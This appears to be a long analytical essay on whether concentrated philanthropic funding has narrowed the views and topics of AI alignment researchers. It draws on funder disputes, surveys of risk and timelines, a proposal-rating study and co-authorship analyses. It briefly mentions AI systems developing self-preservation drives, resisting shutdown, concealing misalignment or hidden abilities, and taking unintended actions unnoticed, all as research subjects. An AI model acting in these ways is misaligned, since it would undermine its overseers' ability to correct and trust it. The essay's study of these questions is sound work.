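It is harder to say whether the collapse changed anyone's research. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy both had roots in effective altruism, so a group that moved from one to the other had little reason to change its views. OpenAI also released ChatGPT the same month, and many researchers would have changed topics in the following year regardless of who funded them. A fair test would compare Future Fund grantees later funded by Open Philanthropy with those who found money elsewhere.

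### Good Ventures pulls back

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that its leaders didn't have the time and energy to engage with so many areas, that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision didn't reflect a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. Given the size of Open Philanthropy's budget, the affected grants probably totalled less than $40 million a year.

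Good Ventures didn't list the areas, but readers pieced together a list in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). It included wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Berger described digital minds as a potential new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring, so Good Ventures was declining to enter a field more than it was leaving one. Digital minds research has some bearing on alignment. One participant argued that developers might pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, an idea closely tied to work on digital minds. Another was sceptical because an AI would worry that the offer was a trick. Researchers are less likely to resolve this disagreement without a funder.

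The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. He described the new policy as a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, since Lightcone worked on AI safety and still couldn't get a grant. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, still felt responsible for them, and had needed "broad strokes" to deal with the areas that caused trouble. He did not want to find that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He also declined to explain particular decisions, because each explanation gave people more to attack, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". Applicants therefore have to guess what he will tolerate, though his reluctance to explain is understandable given the constant criticism.

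The clearest case of a project stopping after a funding cut is Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had been building at Lightcone to help donors other than Jaan Tallinn give to the field. He says he gave it up in large part because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He also says Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and that he too wanted more donors.

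Habryka remained critical, telling Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". Someone who has already lost a grant has less to lose by speaking bluntly and may also bear a grudge, so his criticism is little evidence of whether current grantees hold back. The quarrel also does not seem to have permanently ended access to Moskovitz's money. By 2026 Moskovitz was supplying almost half of SFF's main round and backing Lightcone Commons, a fund that shares a name with Habryka's organisation.

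In the same exchange Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He was talking about Open Philanthropy's own staff, not its grantees, and he was accepting Habryka's description of how they felt because he didn't work in the office himself. His remark therefore doesn't independently confirm the effect. If grantmakers stop recommending projects that they expect the donor to dislike, the field could still narrow, and applicants may never learn the reason. Berger agreed that staff would now be unable to make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, though he would not call the change huge.

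Good Ventures partly reversed its withdrawal in October 2025. Berger wrote that it was now open to supporting work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. He didn't consider this a big change, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. He had already described a major change of direction in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), as Good Ventures neared its intended level of spending. So the withdrawal hurried the funder into looking for other donors, which was at least one effect the critics wanted.

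If grants for digital minds followed, researchers could measure their effect by counting papers and new researchers on the subject before and after the first grants, and comparing the change with that in a neighbouring topic that Good Ventures had funded throughout. A rise on digital minds alone would suggest that funding affected what people studied, but it wouldn't show that anyone changed their mind about whether AI systems matter morally.

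### Right-of-centre policy work

Habryka had also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund AI policy work that was "even slightly right of center", which he attributed to Moskovitz's involvement in the Democratic Party. If so, any group that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would have a reason to avoid Republicans. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance and policy grantmaking, rejected the claim as stated. He first wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. When a reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, he confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, but that theu‌nfunded category was much narrower than Habryka had claimed.

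Muehlhauser thought this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work. He saw a shortage of good projects, not of money. He added that most people in AI policy lean left, whether or not Open Philanthropy funds them. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices.

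Both accounts predict a field with few conservative groups. The list of refused applicants would help distinguish between them if it included strong conservative proposals that no other donor funded, but it would omit anyone who never applied. Public evidence shows that one donor restricted what it would fund, but not that any existing policy group changed its position to suit that donor.

### Groups that carried on with other money

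The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known alignment group to have continued without Open Philanthropy's support. Founded in 2000, it received early grants from Open Philanthropy, but in 2024 Habryka listed it among the organisations that could no longer get the funder's money. Longterm Wiki says MIRI moved from technical research to policy advocacy after acknowledging that its research had failed. By that account the change came from disappointing results, though a group that expects no more research grants from the largest funder also has less to lose by giving up research.

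MIRI's central belief did not move closer to Open Philanthropy's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, now argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, which is far more definite than anything Open Philanthropy has said. So a group can keep an unpopular view if it has other donors. But MIRI held strong views before Open Philanthropy existed and attracted people who shared them, so its case doesn't show how a new group without such a following would behave. Habryka thinks that the ideas attracted the money in such cases, and that support for places like MIRI helped to draw in donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that those donors would have stayed away otherwise.

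Most groups have no such following. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety research, published a postmortem that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises. Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. He described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", and concluded that this pressure results in too little work that wouldn't happen otherwise. This is a rejected applicant's account of the selection effect. However, AI companies had also released features similar to his tools, so the project might have failed even with a grant.

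Accounts can also misleadingly suggest that a funder has withdrawn, as Redwood Research's did. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it kept working, spent $2.9 million and ran down its reserves. The fall could equally reflect a gap between two large grants, each recorded in the year it was awarded. Habryka guessed in 2024, with some hesitation, that Redwood could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the funder was still financing Redwood.

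### METR's choice of donors

METR set out to avoid depending on anyone with a stake in its results. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors brought together by TED, the conference organisation. The donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of them a regular funder of AI safety.

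METR now lists more than fifteen sources of donations, including Pew, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list, although METR doesn't say that it refuses money from Coefficient Giving. METR's stated rules concern AI companies. It takes no payment from them and cannot accept gifts made by or at the direction of people who work at frontier AI companies.

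The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would take donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's remaining conflicts of interest, along with the free model access that companies provide. METR still receives large amounts of free model use. A company that disliked its findings could withdraw this, since no law requires companies to give METR access.

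In 2024, METR concentrated on what AI agents can do. It now also studies whether they might take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. Improvements in AI models are enough to explain this change. METR's page used to give finding new cybersecurity flaws as an example of what AI might do one day, but METR removed the example because AI systems can now do this.

METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research, a claim one would expect on a fundraising page. The results it lists there are more persuasive because they don't all favour one side. METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, which supports people who expect rapid progress. In a randomised trial, it also found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that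 sceptics welcomed.

METR's basic view of the danger has stayed the same, and it is close to Coefficient Giving's. Both worry that humans could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Since METR has a broad set of donors, fear of losing one funder's grant is a poor explanation for this agreement. Shared training or shared evidence could also explain it. METR's staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of AI timelines, so a group that finds new donors may still keep the same ideas.

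Epoch AI, which also measures AI progress, would make a useful comparison with METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. If METR and Epoch AI reached similar conclusions about the same trend using separate data, that agreement would be hard to attribute to Coefficient Giving. However, Habryka has argued that METR and the Alignment Research Center, which also avoided Open Philanthropy's money, absorbed so much of the remaining funding that everyone else had to rely on Open Philanthropy more.

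### Cremer and Kemp's warning

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper in 2021 criticising the study of existential risk. They argued that what they called a techno-utopian approach dominated the field, and that its moral assumptions affected how scholars judged risks. The paper was about existential risk in general, not alignment research, but the two fields shared many funders and readers.

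In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and that the published text was version 28. She said many reviewers were generous and helpful, but others tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Some senior scholars privately told her and her co-author, Luke Kemp, that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Other people thanked them privately, and some who agreed with the paper asked not to be named.

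Several funders replied in the discussion. The philosopher William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the two or their institutions in his decisions. A third person wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and was glad the paper had come out. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organization was also interested in funding critiques. Cremer later complained that MacAskill and his team had shown no interest in following up her proposals for reform.

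The replies are good evidence that no funder had ordered anyone to suppress the paper, but weaker evidence about what would have happened to the next application, since a public promise is easy to make and a grantmaker may mark down a critic without realising it. Even inaccurate warnings could have an effect, because a junior researcher who hears from a senior one that a paper will end their career has a reason to drop it.

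Some readers attributed the hostile reviews to the paper's attempting too much and often asserting its case without arguing it. One thought that a researcher who keeps making bad arguments should eventually lose funding, but admitted that people inside a school of thought struggle to tell bad criticism from unwelcome criticism. Another replied that if funders judge researchers by their conclusions, they will bias research in the same way that journals do when they print only positive results. Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, which suggests that loyalty mattered at least as much as money.

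Cremer and Kemp published under their own names, so their stated view is on record. It is less clear how the argument changed over the 28 versions. The early drafts would show whether reviewers made it more accurate or only safer to publish.

### Counting what people don't say

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He doesn't say how often this happened, whether any of the groups worked on AI, or whether they changed their plans. He was also arguing that donors should build up rivals to Coefficient Giving, and he disclosed a conflict of interest because he runs a fund himself. Still, his account is easy to believe, since any organisation with one main customer asks this sort of question. It leads to self-censorship only if an organisation then drops a plan or a finding that it believed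 was right.

Nobody publishes a list of plans dropped for fear of losing funding. Similarly, if five out of a hundred grantees publicly criticise their funder, the public record would be the same whether only those five had criticisms or another thirty-five had them and stayed quiet. One group of critics of effective altruism, asked for examples of suppressed work, answered that there would be few because suppression prevents publication. They were right, but the same reasoning could also excuse a complete lack of evidence if no one were being deterred.

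Examples of people speaking freely have a similar weakness. Muehlhauser posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, which a colleague had compiled in response to doubts that they would dare to do so. He called it a convenience sample, and it mistakenly included writers from Future Perfect, a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't prevent criticism of AI companies, but they don't show how many grantees held back, and they don't cover criticism of the funder itself.

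### Muehlhauser's answer to Yudkowsky

People may also understate their views rather than hide them. Yudkowsky has contrasted his own message with a milder one common in effective altruism, that nobody can predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone but the chance is worryingly high. He seems to think people choose the milder version largely because of what can be said "in polite company". If so, a field could look more moderate and more united than its members are.

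Muehlhauser answered for himself, not for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that since 2010 his inside view, based on his own reasoning about the problem, has been that if anyone builds superintelligence in anything like current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He attributed his difference from Yudkowsky mainly to epistemic practice. He thinks nobody can be very confident about how a poorly understood technology will turn out in poorly understood circumstances, so he also considers comparisons with other kinds of events and partly defers to others who have thought about the subject. His resulting all-things-considered view is more agnostic and has not always put the chance of disaster above one half.

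His answer is evidence against the charge in his own case. He stated the alarming opinion in public while working for the funder, and encouraged people who share Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly. He also says he formed the opinion five years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, so the funder's grants can't have caused it. But he was a grantmaker, and didn't need anyone's approval for his next grant. A researcher at a small nonprofit who did need it might be more reluctant to say the same thing.

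Under his explanation, a shared funder could also affect people's views. Deferring to other thoughtful people is sensible if they formed their opinions independently. If they share a funder and its reports, and defer to one another, a cautious person will drift towards the middle of the group even without any concern for politeness. This problem affects Muehlhauser's all-things-considered view but not his inside view. An anonymous survey collecting both numbers from researchers could show how much of their agreement comes from deference.

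## Surveys and publication maps: how far alignment researchers agree

A funder can only have manufactured a consensus where alignment researchers agree. Surveys since 2020 suggest that they agree that the danger is serious and, to a lesser extent, on which topics deserve work. They disagree widely about how likely a disaster is and how it would happen. When ten safety researchers independently scored research proposals, any two of them preferred the same one barely more often than if they had tossed coins.

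### Whether the danger is serious

People who think AI is harmless seldom become AI safety researchers, so the field would agree that the danger is serious whoever paid for it. Comparing safety researchers with other people who know the technology is more informative. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for six of them, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists:

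| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
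| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

All three groups thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The safety researchers differed sharply from the others on whether those risks are overstated and whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. But their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so only about seven of them seem to have answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so shared training could plausibly explain their agreement.

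The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the field's ideas. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that clearer explanations would help. But worry could also lead people to read more about the subject, and people who learn the field's vocabulary on a fellowship may pick up its conclusions too.

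The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Some AI researchers complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the results leaned towards alarm. Open Philanthropy was among AI Impacts' funders, and this could have affected how the survey's questions were asked. But few of the respondents are likely to depend on Open Philanthropy's grants, so their answers are some evidence that people can come to take the risk seriously without its money.

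### Which topics deserve work

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied. They had chosen most of the invitees because they had written papers in those areas. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage.
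- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Six of the ten most promising areas involved testing models for dangerous capabilities. Classical theory about how neural networks learn came near the bottom. Respondents agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and least about how to build safeguards and secure hardware. Very few people rated each area. Only three or four rated the top-ranked area, predicting the abilities that models gain as they grow. Sixteen rated the detection of hidden abilities, the most for any area, and gave it 4.38 out of 5 for importance. Respondents were rating their own specialities, so some of this enthusiasm is to be expected.

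Open Philanthropy had already paid for work in several of the top areas, including $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. Its 2025 call for proposals can't explain the earliest replies, because the first invitations went out in December 2024. Its earlier grants could have drawn people to these topics, or Open Philanthropy could have learned the priorities from the experts it consults. O'Brien and colleagues didn't break down the ratings by who paid the respondents, so the results fit both explanations. Three members of the team work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a grantee of Coefficient Giving.

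An earlier survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), found a similar ranking. It covered about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. They were keenest on evaluations and interpretability and least keen on theory. However, they generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio, the company behind the survey, pursues neglected approaches and so had an interest in the finding about coverage, but respondents repeatedly made the same point in their written comments.

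By 2026 some of the field's leaders wanted to shift its priorities. The Centre for Effective Altruism polled attendees of its Summit on Existential Security that February, and 59 let it publish their answers. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. These answers would be surprising if grants had locked in the assumption that loss of control is the main danger.

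But the summit may have produced some of the agreement. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had given them memos by prominent colleagues, several of which argued for more work on human takeovers. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees had voted the memos up themselves and that many had probably answered before reading them. Asking attendees the same questions before they received the memos and again after the meeting would have shown how much the event changed their minds.

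### How likely a disaster is

Three surveys collected numerical estimates of the risk from people in the field. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one in 2020 and published results in 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran another in May 2021. The third is the summit poll.

| Survey | Replies | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
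| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 published | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The averages hide wide disagreement. Answers to Bensinger's survey ranged from 2% or lower to at least 96%. Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Respondents had no consensus on the size of the risk, although nearly all of them thought it was high enough to justify their work.

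Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked how a catastrophe would happen if AI did cause one. They offered five scenarios, including a single hostile superintelligence, a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse, plus "other". The median probabilities for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, but each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. The median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since joining the field, 69% of respondents had become less worried about the hostile superintelligence, though it had received the most written analysis of any scenario.

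The first two surveys were nine months apart, and the median tripled between them. The wording and the respondents differed. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's, and MIRI's staff gave an average of 80%. The format may also have mattered, because the 2020 form offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger let people write any number. A difference of twenty percentage points can therefore come from a survey's design, so anyone comparing grantees with other researchers would have to give both groups the same form.

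In Bensinger's data, the median at OpenAI, which pays its own researchers, was 26%. This matched the median for all respondents with a known employer other than MIRI, a group that includes the OpenAI staff. MIRI's median was much higher, although MIRI had received grants from Open Philanthropy. This rough comparison gives no sign that the source of people's salaries moved them towards one number, but it covers fewer than thirty people.

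Researchers also disagree about how much progress the field has made. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Memos at the summit were divided in the same way.

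### Timelines, and whose forecasts people trust

Predictions of when AGI will arrive are closer together, at least among the field's leaders. The median summit respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and half of the respondents put the date for that 50% chance between 2031 and 2036. When AI Impacts asked researchers in late 2023 about the automation of all jobs, the middle half of answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the difference comes from the AI Impacts survey's stricter definition and earlier date. Selection probably accounts for some of the rest, because people who don't expect AGI until the 2100s have less reason to work on its dangers now.

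Deference to the same people could also make forecasts more alike. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Cotra and Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy at the time.

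So one funder's employees strongly influenced what forum users believed about timelines. If twenty people take their date from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an outsider should count them as roughly one opinion. But the results don't show that money caused the deference. The post that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, gives the example of someone deferring to Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". That is a sensible reason to trust a forecaster, and the report was public, so people could rely on it without applying for a grant. Open Philanthropy's role was to pay someone to think about the question for a long time when few others did.

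The survey probably understates how much people deferred. Some respondents may have preferred to say they had formed their own view, and some of the less popular authorities may themselves have deferred to Cotra. But the respondents were volunteers from two forums, and many may not have been alignment researchers. Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, gave less weight to Cotra's forecast than the respondents did and more weight to professional forecasters, so a grantee could evidently form its own view.

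People can also defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. Most of the researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues in 2024 did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their peers did. They also wrongly believed that most of their peers saw work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research. A newcomer who moved toward the supposed majority view on timelines would have moved away from the view most respondents held. Outspoken researchers could cause this kind of mistake without any influence from a funder. Respondents did, however, accurately predict one another's preferences among research topics, perhaps because papers and job advertisements make those preferences visible.

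### Choosing between proposals

Funders and researchers regularly have to decide which of two projects is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often safety researchers make the same choice, to test whether AI models could match their judgement. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience from the MATS training programme and Constellation, a research centre. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

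Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and every researcher is equally good at recognising it. Two researchers who are each right 62% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53. If they shared some mistakes, each would have to be right less often for them to agree only 53% of the time. These opinions are nearly independent, so combining many of them would help, but each one is weak evidence.

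Agreement was higher in clear cases, reaching 68% when one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they estimate agreement on these at 77%. Discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs of researchers assigned to a proposal closer together. Agreement between members of different pairs was 49% after discussion, counting judgements at every level of confidence.

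The recorded conversations suggest why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, such as how future AI systems will behave or whether a technique will work in new settings. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Some of these researchers had trained through MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds, and they still held different background assumptions.

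However, the exercise provides little evidence about whether the field has too few agendas. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals from questions based largely on 93 real ones by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The real questions came from a few areas, such as controlling untrusted models and building deliberately misaligned ones to study. Researchers could agree completely that these areas matter most and still disagree about nearly every pair of proposals. To look for homogenization, one would have to include proposals from outside the usual agendas and see whether researchers all marked them down.

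### Who writes papers with whom

A co-authorship map is a network in which each point is an author and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, built one to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They worked in four steps:

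1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025.
2. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They gave each paper a score, the number of safety terms divided by all matching terms. A paper with only safety terms scores 1, one with only ethics terms scores 0, and anything between is mixed. Authors got scores based on all their papers.
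4. They linked the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, and counted how many links joined people in the same field.

The result was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller call evidence of a schism. But the method makes a high figure likely, because the papers that link two authors also determine each author's field. If two people write two papers on jailbreaks together, both become safety authors, and their link counts as a collaboration within safety. An author with only safety papers can never have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count toward both their records. Every link between the fields must therefore involve an author with a mixed record, and the 83.1% depends on how the method sorts these authors, who make up 51% of the network.

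Roytburg and Miller checked the 83.1% figure by shuffling the authors' labels at random. Shuffling also removes the built-in connection between labels and co-authorship links, so it can't show how much of the figure the method produced. A better check would classify each author in a linked pair by papers written without the other.

Their other measurements suggest a more modest divide. Within five steps along the network, 16.9% of safety and ethics authors can reach one another, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, but they still lie on 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few people is unrelated to the divide.

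The map also leaves out preprints, web posts and company reports, where a lot of alignment research appears. Roytburg and Miller say that separate funding, conferences and departments help keep the fields apart, but they didn't measure funding. Distance from ethics doesn't show that safety researchers agree among themselves, but it does matter for Miller's diversity condition. Many ethics researchers think that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers are less likely to meet that objection early if they seldom write with anyone who holds it.

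Topic maps would be a more direct way to look for homogenization. A researcher converts each abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups papers with similar lists, and counts the papers in each group every year. The Herfindahl index can then measure concentration among topics, as it does among funders. Ten equally popular topics give an index of 0.1, or ten effective topics. If one topic grows to half of all papers and the other nine share the rest equally, the index rises to 0.28 and the effective number falls to 3.6, even though all ten topics remain. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* compared attention to topics with grant money, but it didn't compare the topics of individual grantees with those of similar researchers who had other funding.

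### The missing test

Nobody appears to have compared alignment researchers' views or topics by source of funding while holding training and employer fixed. None of the surveys described here reported results by funder. A study could estimate the effect with an equation of this form:

*view after the decision* = *b* × *funded* + *view before* + *training cohort* + *employer* + *other causes*

Here *funded* is 1 for people who received the funder's money and 0 for the rest, and *b* is the average change that goes with funding among people who started with similar views, trained together and have the same kind of employer. The researchers running the study would need:

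- a list of applicants, including those the funder turned down, with any scores from its assessors
- each person's sources of income by year, including money that reached them through another organisation
- their training programme, cohort, mentor and employer
- anonymous answers on risk, timelines and research agendas, from before the funding decision and again two or three years later
- their papers, preprints and web posts over the same period, for a topic map

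Answers from before the grant decision would test for selection, and later answers would show any change after the grant. Comparing applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed would make the groups more alike in ability and ambition. The study should check whether the spread of grantees' answers shrinks as well as whether their average moves.

Controlling for training and employer would remove any influence Coefficient Giving has through them, since it pays for some of the training and supports many of the employers. A study could find no effect among people from the same MATS cohort even if MATS had changed the views of the entire cohort. The researchers should therefore estimate *b* with and without those controls. A large difference would suggest that any influence works mainly through courses and workplaces, though people may also choose courses and workplaces that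 suit their existing views.

The study would have to be larger than the existing surveys of the field. Risk estimates at the 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a simple comparison would need about 90 funded and 90 unfunded people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in average estimates. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in the spread would take about as many. At the 10% response rate of the two 2025 surveys, the researchers would have to invite 1,800 people, more than the field could easily supply. At the 56% response rate that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett achieved, they would have to invite about 320.

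Coefficient Giving holds the list of rejected applicants, so an outside team would need its cooperation to survey them and a way to keep their answers from its grantmakers. Anyone could make a cruder comparison without permission, because Berg and colleagues published their anonymised data and some respondents named their employer. Matching those employers to grant records would show whether views differ with an employer's funding, but not whether the views or the funding came first.

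## Statistical studies of funding and agreement in other sciences

Alignment research lacks such a comparison, but scholars of science have made similar ones in biomedicine, economics and engineering. They had far more data, including the careers of thousands of scientists and robot experiments that tested tens of thousands of published claims. None of these fields depends on a single foundation, so the results apply to Coefficient Giving only by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

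### Whether independent teams are more reliable

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 claims from 3,363 biomedical articles, each stating that a certain drug makes a certain gene more or less active. They compared the claims with data from LINCS L1000, a programme that used robots to measure how thousands of chemicals affect gene activity. A claim counted as replicated if the measurements showed a change in the same direction.

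By that test, 55.6% of the claims replicated, against 50.3% expected by chance. Some of the failures occurred because a drug's effect on a gene can depend on the cell type and the dose. Danchev and colleagues therefore focused on the 21,181 claims for which the robots' results were consistent across conditions. In that group, claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance, and claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5% more often, so agreement in the literature was, on average, evidence that a claim would replicate.

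Agreement between papers was weaker evidence when a few authors had written most of them. For 2,493 claims with more than one supporting paper, the team measured how far the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. They also gave each claim a centralisation score, which is zero if every author wrote the same number of papers on it and rises if a few authors wrote most of them. The odds of replication were 0.36 times as high for claims from the most centralised community as for claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from the most centralised would have a 52% chance (odds of 1.08 to 1). By the team's estimate, a widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

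Two papers on the same claim also agreed more often if they shared an author (98.9% of the time) than if they didn't (88.9%), so disagreement was ten times as common between separate teams. A manufactured consensus would produce this combination of more agreement and less reliability. But some of the agreement has a more innocent explanation, since a team that uses the same cells and doses twice should get the same answer twice. Its claim may then be true under those conditions but not others.

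The study is observational, and centralised communities may have chosen harder claims. More importantly for alignment research, Danchev and colleagues didn't look at funding. Two groups with the same funder but different staff and methods would count as independent in their data. Their result is a stronger reason to worry about a few people appearing on many papers, or many groups using the same technique, than about a shared funder. A shared funder matters here if it causes those overlaps, for example by paying for the training programmes where researchers meet their future co-authors. Author lists are public, so anyone could calculate the same centralisation score for well-known alignment findings.

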